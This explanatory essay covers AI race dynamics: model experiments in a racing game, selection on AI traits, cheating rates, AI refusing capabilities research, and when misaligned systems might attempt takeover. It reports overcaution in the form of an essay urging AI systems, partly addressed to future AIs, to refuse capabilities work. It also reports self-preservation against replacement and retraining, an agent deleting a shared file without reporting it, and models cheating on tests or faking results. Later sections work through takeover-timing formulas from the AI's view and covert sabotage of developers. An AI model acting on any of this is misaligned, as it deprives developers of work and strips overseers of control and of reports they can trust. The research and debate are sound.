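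People varied far more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano's games fell almost entirely into three and Opus 5's into two. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since 340 people are bound to vary more than repeated runs of one model. Still, a model can match the human average without behaving like a typical person or showing the variety found across a population.

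The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap in progress, but that model chose Unsafe so rarely that the predictions distinguished its two choices no better than chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that language models generally tend to take risks when behind.

The instructions affected the models' choices much more than whether a company was leading or trailing did. When the researchers described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. A developer could presumably make the same model a careful or a reckless adviser by changing a sentence in its prompt.

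Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model understood the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. Much stronger models such as Opus 5 would probably do better, but plausible moves don't prove that a model is keeping track of the race.

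### Races with three to five companies

For larger races, Pham and colleagues used only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano's figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model became steadily less safe as companies joined, contrary to what the evolutionary game suggests. This is a poor test because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

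Position had some effect on GPT-5-nano. Without any description of the executive, it chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, 30 percent in the middle and 33 percent in last place, as one would expect if laggards gamble. With an executive described as strongly risk-seeking, the order reversed, to 63, 54 and 50 percent. The researchers suspect that this is the selection effect again, because companies that have already taken more risks end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano, without a description of the executive, chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position.

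### What a better test would need

These experiments are better evidence about how a rivalry can develop than about how AI companies behave. The result on copying among human players shows that people can start playing unsafely without being unusually willing to take risks, and executives might well do the same. But a £2 prize is a weak substitute for control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a setback in the game hurt nobody except the winner. Companies also have boards, staff who can resign and regulators who can punish them. Language models are even weaker stand-ins for companies than human players are, although their choices would matter in their own right if developers let them make such decisions.

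The experiments share rules, and Han co-authored both of them and the original game, so an independent group should repeat the work.

A better experiment would give one player a head start at random, so that being ahead was no longer a sign of having been careless. Whoever won, one player's recklessness would endanger both players and perhaps also a charity donation representing outsiders. Losing would never pay more than winning. The experiment would also need a control group that develops technology without rivals, because every player in the existing study was in a race, so it could not measure how much unsafe play competition causes. Using teams of experienced managers and larger sums of money would make the results more relevant to companies.

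To detect a difference of eight percentage points between leaders and laggards, about the same as between the 10 and 60 percent risk levels, such a study would need roughly 140 people in each position, or somewhat more because paired players influence each other. Players should see each other's progress in only some pairs, since real developers often have to guess how far along their rivals are. A separate condition could hide the exact odds of a setback, because developers may misjudge their own risks.

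Varying the size of the head start would distinguish the theories. If leaders cut corners when their random lead is small but not when it is large, their behaviour fits the one-shot race, and the better-placed developer usually wins, but with more danger. If players slightly behind take more risks than the leaders, while those far behind hold back, the results fit *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and a less careful developer has a real chance of winning.

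## How the values of AI systems affect who gets there first

AI systems have stable tendencies, such as how readily they cheat, admit mistakes or refuse a request, though most models of the race treat them as tools that do whatever their developers decide. Competition among developers affects which of these tendencies become common. As AI systems take over more of the research, the tendencies also begin to affect which developer is fastest.

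### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI systems much as it shapes animals. Selection can happen without genes, as long as systems differ (variation), new systems resemble the ones they came from (retention), and some leave more descendants than others (differential success). AI plausibly meets all three conditions, since companies offer many models, build new ones with the data and methods of the old ones, and drop those that lose customers.

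Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, which spread at people's expense whether or not they intend to. A system that only avoids getting caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding system can, and will occasionally find a profitable move that the law-abiding system rules out. Companies that use the less scrupulous system and spend little time supervising it would then outcompete the rest. Selection could also work quickly, because its effect depends on the number of generations, and AI systems might eventually go through several in a few minutes.

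The obvious reply is that developers choose their systems' traits deliberately, whereas nobody designs wild animals. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits evolve, has a term for each side of this disagreement:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, such as the percentage of tasks on which a model cheats. w is the number of successors a model leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between a model and its successors. The first term measures selection and is positive if models that cheat more leave more successors. The second term measures how much the trait changes between models and their successors, which for AI depends mostly on training.

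Suppose one model cheats on 2 percent of tasks and another on 10 percent, an average of 6 percent. Developers build two successors from the first model and three from the second. If every successor cheats as often as its predecessor, the average rises to 6.8 percent. If developers also train one percentage point of cheating out of each successor, the average falls to 5.8 percent, because training removes more cheating than selection adds.

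The second term is usually small among animals because offspring resemble their parents on average. AI developers can make it large by deliberately training away traits they have noticed, so Hendrycks's argument works best for traits they can't see or don't mind. Selection can spread a trait that nobody has measured, and developers may welcome a harmful one, such as a talent for misleading sales pitches, if it makes money.

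### What models learn from winning an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales, votes and attention. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people picked their favourite. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the results for harmful content.

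Models trained the second way won 50.5 to 57.5 percent of contests against their original versions. The table shows the percentage of their messages that had each problem.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
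| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell even though the model became better at attracting attention.

Winning and deceiving are less closely linked than El and Zou's abstract suggests. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 percent gain raised deception by 5.7 percent. With the same method, Qwen misrepresented products 57 percent more often and gained almost no sales, so training can apparently make a model more deceptive without helping it win. Because El and Zou compare the trained models with the originals,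 some of the increase in deception might also come from extra training of any kind.

The simulated customers saw only the sales pitches, so a false claim never led to a returned product, a bad review or a lawsuit. This setup resembles a one-off sale to a stranger more than a contract with a business that will notice if the model doesn't work. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, so the gain in sales was not just an artifact of using simulated customers.

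### Cheating rates by developer

How often a model cheats on its assigned work is more relevant to research than how it behaves when writing sales pitches. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. One scenario asks an agent to free up space in a shared file store. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

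The next table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
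| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models also lead Artificial Analysis' index. But capability doesn't explain the differences, since Fable 5.2 ranked above Astra on that index and cheated about five times as often. Google's rates range from 8 to 63 percent, so it is hard to predict how a new model will behave just from knowing who developed it. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates.

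In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that every model in its hacking tests tried to cheat some of the time, and that the rate likewise showed no clear trend with capability. The institute concludes that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. This supports the reply to Hendrycks, because it means training decisions can outweigh any pressure towards cheating.

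There is evidence that competition puts pressure on developers to tolerate cheating by their models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks and checked how they solved them. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Anyone who compared only the scores could easily have picked a worse model because it cheated more. A developer that is behind and needs a good score to raise money therefore has an incentive to leave cheating alone.

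Instructions can reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. The strictest prompt that Kouremetis tried lowered the cheating rate from 33 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Anti-cheating prompts also made four models cheat more. Cheating may also be a sign of more serious misbehaviour. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

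Whether competition favours honest or dishonest systems therefore depends largely on how closely buyers check the work. Businesses that rely on a model every day have a reason to check, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models cheat least, have many business customers. This could be because the market rewards honesty or because rich developers can afford more training against cheating, and the figures don't show which.

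### How scruples change a developer's speed

AI systems' values matter more to the race as AI does more of the research. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If that is right and Claude refused to help with research on new capabilities, the company would slow to about 59 percent of its present pace (1/1.7). A rival that started level and kept its own AI's help would be about five months ahead after a year. If AI made research five times as fast, the same refusal would put the company almost ten months behind.

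Milder scruples slow a developer less. A system that reports faults in its own work causes delays, because its developer has to stop and fix them. A system that stays silent avoids that delay but may cause a longer one later. Suppose an AI system doing research reports 40 successful experiments, and 15 are fake. Its developer must either recheck all 40 or build on results more than a third of which are fake.

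Fake results probably do more damage to safety research than to capability research. If an AI fakes an improvement in training, its developer will probably notice when the next model is no better, but a fake safety result may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. AISI names safety research as a field where cheating is especially dangerous because success is hard to verify. A developer with a dishonest AI could therefore advance almost as fast while its safety work fell behind.

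### Why an AI might not want a successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI with goals of its own would often have good reason not to improve itself. The more capable successor it helped to build might pursue goals that conflict with its own, which is the same worry people have about more capable AI. The usual forecast is that such an AI would improve itself as soon as it could, since more capability helps with almost any goal.

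The standard example of a misaligned AI is one that cares only about making paper clips. Salib uses it to work through the ways in which this AI might try to build a successor that shares its goal:

- If it copies its goal into the successor, and the goal is to make as many paper clips as possible itself, it has created a stronger competitor for steel.
- If both systems train on one shared measure of success, they may still learn to value different things. The first might have learned to love bending metal into clips, while the second discovers that casting them is faster and comes to value casting.
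- If it runs many exact copies of itself, the copies may compete, and large groups often behave in ways that no member intended.
- If it only runs itself on faster chips, the danger is smaller. But it may have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and thinking much faster could still change its priorities.

An AI that retrains itself faces the same problem as one that trains a separate system, because the resulting AI may have different goals from the original.

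What happens then depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see danger, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align successors |
| Improve, align, see danger | Improves without stopping |
| See danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors |
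| See danger, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib considers the third row by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a smarter AI might be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". People and AI would then both be trying to solve alignment, and people would have a fair chance of solving it first.

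AI systems might commonly gain capabilities in a dangerous order, but Salib thinks the reason would often be reassuring. If they regularly learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than AI research. People can already do AI research, so they would probably solve alignment soon too.

That step is less convincing than the rest. One commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay about whether AI should help build its successors, points out that an AI has advantages human researchers lack. It can examine and change its own program, and the methods that produced it are also the best available for producing something similar. It may have to preserve only its own character, while people have to get human values into a system that is nothing like them. An AI could therefore find its own alignment problem manageable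 while people still hadn't solved theirs.

Events in 2026 also count against the simplest version of Salib's prediction. GPT-4 could explain why one AI should fear a more capable one, yet later models do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Evidently, a model can state the argument without acting on it. Salib's argument applies to systems that pursue goals over long periods and care what happens after they are replaced, which may not describe today's models. AI has also not yet reached the level at which Salib expects progress to stall, so the prediction could still come true.

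### Refusing to do the research

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim turns this prediction into a recommendation that AI systems should decline any research that doesn't mainly improve safety. It is partly addressed to future systems that might read it. Manheim argues that a model that speeds up progress gains little for itself, because its developer will discard it when the next one is ready, and its successor probably won't share its goals. Even an AI that cared nothing for people could lose if competition drove every system to use all its resources to survive.

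The first objection is that developers can train the refusal away. Manheim accepts that they could keep trying until they got a system that complied. A system might learn to comply only on tasks that look like its training, but a developer that monitors output will notice if its AI stops producing useful research.

A partial refusal might achieve little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each attempt at retraining takes two weeks and has a one-in-ten chance of producing a system that will do capabilities research. A single developer would fail nine times on average and lose 18 weeks. If three developers try at the same time, the first willing system appears after an average of 2.7 failed rounds, or a little over five weeks. The developer that gets it takes the lead and uses it to build the next system, so selection spreads the willing system.

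An AI might reason that if it holds back, another company's AI will go ahead. Many human researchers tell themselves the same thing. In Gan's model of the race, restraint by one of three developers achieved only about a quarter as much as restraint by all three, and an AI that holds back alone can't expect to do much better.

However, AI systems might coordinate more easily than people. Salib suggests that they could show each other their code, or predict each other's choices if they were copies of the same model. The first few systems able to do the research would also be a much smaller group than the world's AI laboratories. Another commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that people race partly because they disagree about the danger. If the danger is real, more capable AI systems should become more certain of it and so agree more easily.

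Tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, companies and AI systems, have produced both kinds of behaviour. Participants describe one exercise in which the AIs were all misaligned and all declined to build superintelligence because they didn't expect to control it. In another, the American AI stopped contributing to capabilities until its company put people the AI trusted in charge, but was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. A participant in a similar exercise called that exercise unrealistic because it had started with an optimistic mix of AI values. People played the AIs, so the exercises show only that informed people find such choices plausible.

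The American AI's demand also shows why many people would rather have an obedient system than a principled one. An AI that refuses research on its own judgement might refuse to be corrected or shut down on the same grounds. Salib suggests that AI systems could stop people from building better ones by corrupting the developers' data and adding bugs to their code. Open refusal is much less dangerous than this kind of sabotage, because the developer knows about it and can still decide what to do. But a developer that punishes open refusal gives a system that objects to the work a reason to resist in secret.

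Obedience has its own drawback in a race, since an obedient system will go as fast as its developer orders. If every developer has one, the AI systems won't restrain the race, and its pace will depend entirely on the incentives of companies and governments. A compromise would be a system that tells its developer when it thinks a successor is unsafe, explains why, and leaves the decision to people. One commenter doubts that developers would listen, because the evidence might be hard for people to follow and everyone involved would want to continue.

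### Which systems have reason to hurry

A misaligned system that can pass on its goals has much more reason to speed up research than one that can't. Suppose a system cares only whether its goals eventually win. If it helps build a successor now, there is a chance a that the successor will share its goals. If it first works on alignment, that chance rises to b, but there is only a chance k that it will still be in a position to use what it has learned. By then its developer may have replaced it, or a rival's system may have won. Waiting is better if

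kb > a, or k > a/b

A system that is already good at aligning successors, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.95, should wait only if k is above 95 percent. One that is bad at it, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, should wait if k is above 20 percent. The first therefore has a strong reason to hurry, while the second can tolerate a great deal of risk as it waits.

Rivals can change the second system's decision. Suppose it needs a year to learn how to align successors, and each rival has a 5 percent chance per month of making its efforts pointless. With one rival, k is 0.95¹², or 54 percent, and the system should wait. With three rivals, k is 0.95³⁶, or 16 percent, and it should build a successor at once, although the successor will probably not share its goals. Competition among developers can therefore remove the caution Salib expects, unless the AI systems coordinate. A planned replacement has a similar effect,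 because a system that expects its developer to retire it in three months can't spend a year on alignment. It might consider bidding for power itself.

An aligned system faces a similar choice, with its developers' goals in place of its own. If it can't make a safe successor, it will want to slow down and tell its developers why. The systems with the fewest reservations about building a successor are a misaligned one that can align its successors with itself, an aligned one that can align them with its developers, and one that neither notices the alignment problem nor cares about it. All three might look like excellent researchers, so a developer that chose among them by output alone could easily pick the misaligned or the careless one.

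### A scenario in which caution first loses and then wins

The AI Futures Project's fictional scenario from early 2026 follows three American companies with different attitudes to these risks. At the start of 2027, OpenBrain is one month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and a Chinese developer is much further behind. By the summer, OpenBrain spends 3 percent of its computing power on safety and Elaris spends 7 percent. NeuroMorph raises its share from 4 to 9 percent after its model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die.

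The most important difference between the companies is the design of their models. OpenBrain lets its AI reason in internal numbers instead of readable text, which makes it more capable and harder to understand. NeuroMorph soon does the same. Elaris finds that it can no longer reliably catch such a model cheating, so it keeps the readable design and falls further behind, despite having more computing power.

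Safety spending can explain little of this loss. If all the remaining computing power went to capability research and progress were proportional to it, devoting 7 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 3 would delay Elaris by about ten days over eight months. Refusing a more efficient design can cause a much longer delay. Comparisons of safety budgets could therefore miss the precautions that slow a developer most.

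Elaris starts to catch up by using NeuroMorph's research to train a model with the more efficient design but without the bad behaviour. In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, the first superhuman AI researcher, which is misaligned and tries to align its successors with itself. When a memo about this leaks in October, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge. The president then has Agent-4 shut down, which leaves the United States behind China for the first time. In November the government forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris, whose model has looked more trustworthy in tests. By December the United States has narrowly regained the lead, and the merged company devotes 20 percent of its computing power to alignment and control.

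The scenario's main author thinks honesty in one model helps keep the next one honest. Because Elaris's earlier model was truthful about its own behaviour, its developers could see when its values began to drift and correct them before building a successor. The author also warns that this is fragile because other goals that emerge in training can outweigh honesty.

Elaris wins because people find out that OpenBrain's AI is dangerous and the government gives OpenBrain's chips to Elaris, not because Elaris is faster. This only works if the runner-up is close behind. Had Elaris been a year behind, the president would have had to choose between a dangerous AI and a long period of Chinese leadership. The victory is also incomplete, since Agent-4 has already escaped, and it and a misaligned Chinese AI eventually get three quarters of the universe in a negotiated settlement.

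The author assumed that alignment would be slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent than in the group's previous scenario. Kokotajlo, a colleague of the author, found the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". One reader doubted that four deaths in a hospital would change public policy.

A government could also choose the less cautious company. If the Trump administration had been deciding which company got the country's chips during its dispute with Anthropic over military uses, it might have given more weight to a system's willingness to follow orders than to the system's honesty.

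## Why the first to act may be the one that overrates itself

When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the one that takes it is often the one that most overrates its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so in 1859. He reportedly said "a few rabbits could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

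### The arithmetic of the curse

Suppose a step would do more harm than good, and each of N actors has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor has a 5 percent chance (p) of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 23 percent with five actors and practically 100 percent with 500.

In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, this happens even though everyone wants what is best for all and is as likely to be too cautious as too bold. As the group grows, the average of its estimates becomes more accurate but the highest estimate becomes less accurate, and whether anybody acts depends on the highest one. Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much,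 since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

The curse can also block good steps that need everyone's consent. If five companies must all agree to a worthwhile pause, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause fails 23 percent of the time.

Some people think the curse does more good than harm, as the title of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than the ones who did damage, but they add that the curse may have helped societies that were otherwise too deferential. Both points are reasonable, but the historical record is a poor guide to irreversible steps.

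### Five companies and one estimate

Suppose five companies are each deciding whether to let an AI system run their research without human checks. The real chance of disaster is 10 percent. Each company's estimate is right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates averages about 4 percent, and the company with that estimate is the most likely to go ahead. If each company proceeds when its own estimate is below 5 percent, any given company has a 16 percent chance of proceeding, but there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will.

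Real companies' errors probably aren't independent, because the companies read the same research and hire one another's staff. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the lowest estimate averages about 6 percent instead of 4. Shared errors therefore reduce the selection effect, but they also make it more likely that all five companies underestimate the risk at once, in which case none of them is likely to object.

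Rivalry adds a motive that the original model leaves out. Tan links the curse to the "saviour premium", the extra reason a developer has to hurry if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rivals'. The developer that most overrates the safety of its AI then has the strongest reason to go first.

Experienced bidders protect themselves from the winner's curse by bidding less than they think an item is worth. They ask what it would be worth if everyone else valued it less than they do. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious actors should be in an example where the true value of a step and each actor's error in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

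In the example of the five companies, the company with the lowest estimate should raise it by about 6 percentage points, from 4 percent to 10 percent, and would then stop. This assumes that the company knows nothing else about the risk.

A company that makes this correction can't make its rivals do the same. If four of the five hold back altogether, the chance that any company proceeds falls from 58 percent to 16 percent, but the one company that ignores the curse then makes the decision alone.

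A vote works better. If the companies go ahead only when at least three of them estimate the risk at below 5 percent, they go ahead about 3 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recommend majority votes and point to a precedent for waiting. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. But the scientists had less to lose by waiting than a company that has to pay for its chips.

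### Systems that overrate their own strength

The blogger Peter McCluskey made a similar argument about AI systems in 2023. Before any system is able to take over the world, one will mistakenly believe that it can, and it will try before a rival does. McCluskey gave something like this a chance of over 10 percent, on the following assumptions:

- AI becomes smarter than any single person through the same kinds of advances as in the previous decade, at no more than five times the pace.
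- The leading systems are at least as varied as they were in 2023, and some judge their own abilities much more wisely than others.
- AI systems are not much more averse to risk than people are.
- The goals of the leading systems are at least somewhat bad for people.

A brilliant system could still get such an important judgement wrong. McCluskey compares it to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. It would be very good at tasks that give it quick feedback, such as influencing public opinion, but worse at predicting the course of a war, because it couldn't test its ideas about cause and effect. High intelligence doesn't protect people from this kind of mistake either. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) gives the example of Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later became a creationist.

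titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, simulated the selection effect with 1,000 misaligned systems. Each needs ten years of preparation for a good chance of success. Their estimates of the time they need average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. Most of the systems are roughly right, but the first attempt usually comes after about 3.8 years.

The number of systems strongly affects how long the first one waits before acting. With ten systems, the first attempt usually comes after about 7.5 years, but with three, there is a one-in-eight chance that even the first to act waits the full ten years.

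A second simulation is more realistic because developers release the systems one after another over five years. The preparation a system needs falls from ten years for the earliest to one year for the latest, and later systems estimate it more accurately. The early systems therefore have a head start but are the worst at judging their chances. The median first attempt comes after 1.7 years, and the median shortfall in preparation is 7.6 years.

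The result can reverse if early systems know they face a very long wait. titotal spread the releases over 50 years and let the preparation time fall from 100 years to one. The early systems were still preparing when later, more accurate ones overtook them, so the first attempt was competent. But when the preparation time started at 70 years instead, the first attempt was premature again.

titotal presents these numbers as illustrations. Every system in the simulations is planning an attack, which is a large assumption. If only two or three independent systems are ever misaligned, the first to act might be well prepared. titotal expects more than that, partly because each version of a model may count as a separate system. A very fast intelligence explosion would also undermine the argument, since a system could go from harmless to overwhelming before a weaker one had time to try.

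### Acting early without a mistake

A system that judges its chances perfectly may still make an attempt that will probably fail. Let A be its chance of success now, B its chance if it waits, and q the chance that nobody else will have acted first. The comparison is the one a system faces when deciding whether to build a successor: if failing and being too late are equally bad, it does better to act now when

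A > qB

Suppose a system has a 30 percent chance of success if it acts now and would have an 80 percent chance in a year, but has only a 30 percent chance of still being first by then. Waiting gives it a 24 percent chance overall (0.3 × 0.8), so it acts now, even though it puts its chance of failure at 70 percent. It would wait only if its chance of still being first were above 37.5 percent.

The same reasoning gives the best moment to act. Let the system's chance of success after t months be 1 − e^(−gt), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Let h be the hazard rate of losing its opportunity, so that the chance of still having it after t months is e^(−ht). The product of the two is highest when the system's chance of success reaches

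g/(g + h)

In the next table, g is 0.10 a month and each rival adds 0.05 a month to h.

| Rivals | Time before acting | Chance of success when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 months | 67% |
| 3 | 5 months | 40% |
| 9 | 2 months | 18% |

More rivals therefore lead to earlier and weaker attempts, even when no system overrates itself. If the rivals follow the same rule, each will act sooner because it expects the others to, and the first attempt may come earlier still.

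*Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that further training, like rivals and planned replacement, can put pressure on a system to act early, because it could change the system's goals. From the system's point of view, that could be as bad as losing to a rival. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that clumsy or partial attempts are more plausible than they seemed in early theories, because developers now retrain and replace models so often.

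Haste and error need different remedies. Better self-knowledge would stop a system that mistakes a 5 percent chance for 60 percent, but not one that acts out of haste. Slowing the race would reduce the pressure to hurry without correcting the overestimate. Haste and error can also combine, since a system under time pressure needs only a moderate overestimate to decide to act.

Theories that assume a takeover attempt always succeeds leave out both problems. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that weighs confronting its developers against the risk that they will shut it down. It omits failed takeovers to keep the analysis simple, so it applies only to a system strong enough to win reliably.

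### Whether better judgement would prevent early attempts

One reply to McCluskey is that training weeds out systems that judge themselves badly. A system that overrates its forecasts of share prices loses money, and its developer fixes or drops it. This should make AI systems well calibrated about anything they can practise. But a system can't practise taking over the world, and being right about share prices may not help it predict how governments would respond to an attempt.

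A system might also learn to judge its chances of success before it is strong enough to succeed. Sailors planning a mutiny usually keep quiet until they have enough support to win. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* argues similarly that the range between AI too weak to frighten anyone and AI too capable to fail may be very narrow, and that a system within it would probably realise this and wait. If so, the first attempt that people notice might succeed.

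Participants in the discussion of *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagree about how rational such a system would be. One expects any system with more than about a 5 percent chance of success to reason quite well. Another thinks that even a system that understands the world well might misjudge its own values and what its later versions will want, because training may not have rewarded that ability. Neither has much evidence, but McCluskey's argument requires only that one of the systems that want power be a poor judge. Even a system that reasons perfectly would act early if the timing rule favoured doing so.

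Similar models probably make similar mistakes. If five systems share all their errors, the chance that at least one wrongly decides to act is 5 percent, compared with 23 percent if their errors are independent. But when one makes that mistake, all five do. Thousands of copies of a single model are therefore less likely to make a premature attempt than thousands of different models, but their attempt could be much larger.

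A system that understands the winner's curse could also correct for its own optimism, as experienced bidders do. It would distrust a high estimate of its chances, especially if other systems in a similar position had chosen to wait. But correcting makes a system slower to act, which gives a rival that doesn't correct more time to go first.

### Bargaining with a system that might fail

A system has less reason to gamble if it can gain by cooperating. In *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the AI publication Transformer quotes the argument that "if you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

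Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a misaligned AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. To get it to cooperate, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, and it might not believe them.

An AI that cares less about each extra dollar the more it has is far cheaper to satisfy. Forethought gives one such AI the utility function

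u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. The AI's utility can never exceed 1, so a rebellion with a 50 percent chance of unlimited wealth is worth about 0.5 to it. If the AI believes there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time, that is roughly 10 cents a day.

Whether an AI accepts a deal depends on what it believes its chances of success are, even if it is wrong. Suppose its real chance is 5 percent but it believes the chance is 60 percent. If it thinks people are only 51 percent likely to pay, no sum will satisfy it. Deals therefore work best on systems that know they would probably lose, and worst on the overconfident systems that are most likely to act first.

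Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* looks at AI systems with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining lasting power. Such a system has little to lose by bargaining, because its successor may not share its goals. It could agree to reveal that it is misaligned in return for a donation to a foundation that serves its interests.

Redwood Research compares the obstacles with Fearon's explanation of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Each side may hide its strength, want something that can't be shared, or doubt the other's promises. Redwood considers the last the main difficulty, while *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic that people can make their promises credible.

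AI systems might also agree among themselves to wait until their chances improve. That could prevent an early failure, but it wouldn't help people. titotal doubts that such an agreement would last, because even a mostly rational group couldn't be sure that all its members were rational.

### Whether a failed attempt would change anything

A failed takeover attempt is useful only if people respond to it. Suppose ten systems make attempts one after another, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent if nobody responds to the failures, but it stays at 5 percent if developers withdraw every similar system after the first failure. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers a policy like this, in which a developer that sees a clear and competent attempt stops using all its AI systems until it can show again that they are safe. A developer might instead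 only increase its monitoring, which would be less disruptive but leave more risk.

titotal expects the public to demand a strong response. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident slowed the growth of nuclear power. In titotal's view, people who survived several attempts at world conquest would not carry on as before.

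*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) is much less hopeful. It argues that an effective warning has to come early enough, shock people, happen suddenly and surprise them. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy must be ready. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, yet societies have done little to prepare for another pandemic. If AI helped to cause one, that would be hard to prove, and the response would probably include more AI for medicine. A cyberattack on essential services could lead companies to buy AI for defence. The post concludes that there may be no warning that produces an adequate response.

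The post leaves the case of AI systems acting on their own to future work. An open bid for power by such a system would meet some of the conditions better than a pandemic would, because it would be easier to blame on AI and harder to use as an argument for more AI. But if the first system to act is also a poor planner, its attempt may look like a software fault. titotal admits that one feeble attempt could make people complacent and relies on a series of stronger ones to change their minds, but that series may not happen if misaligned systems are rare.

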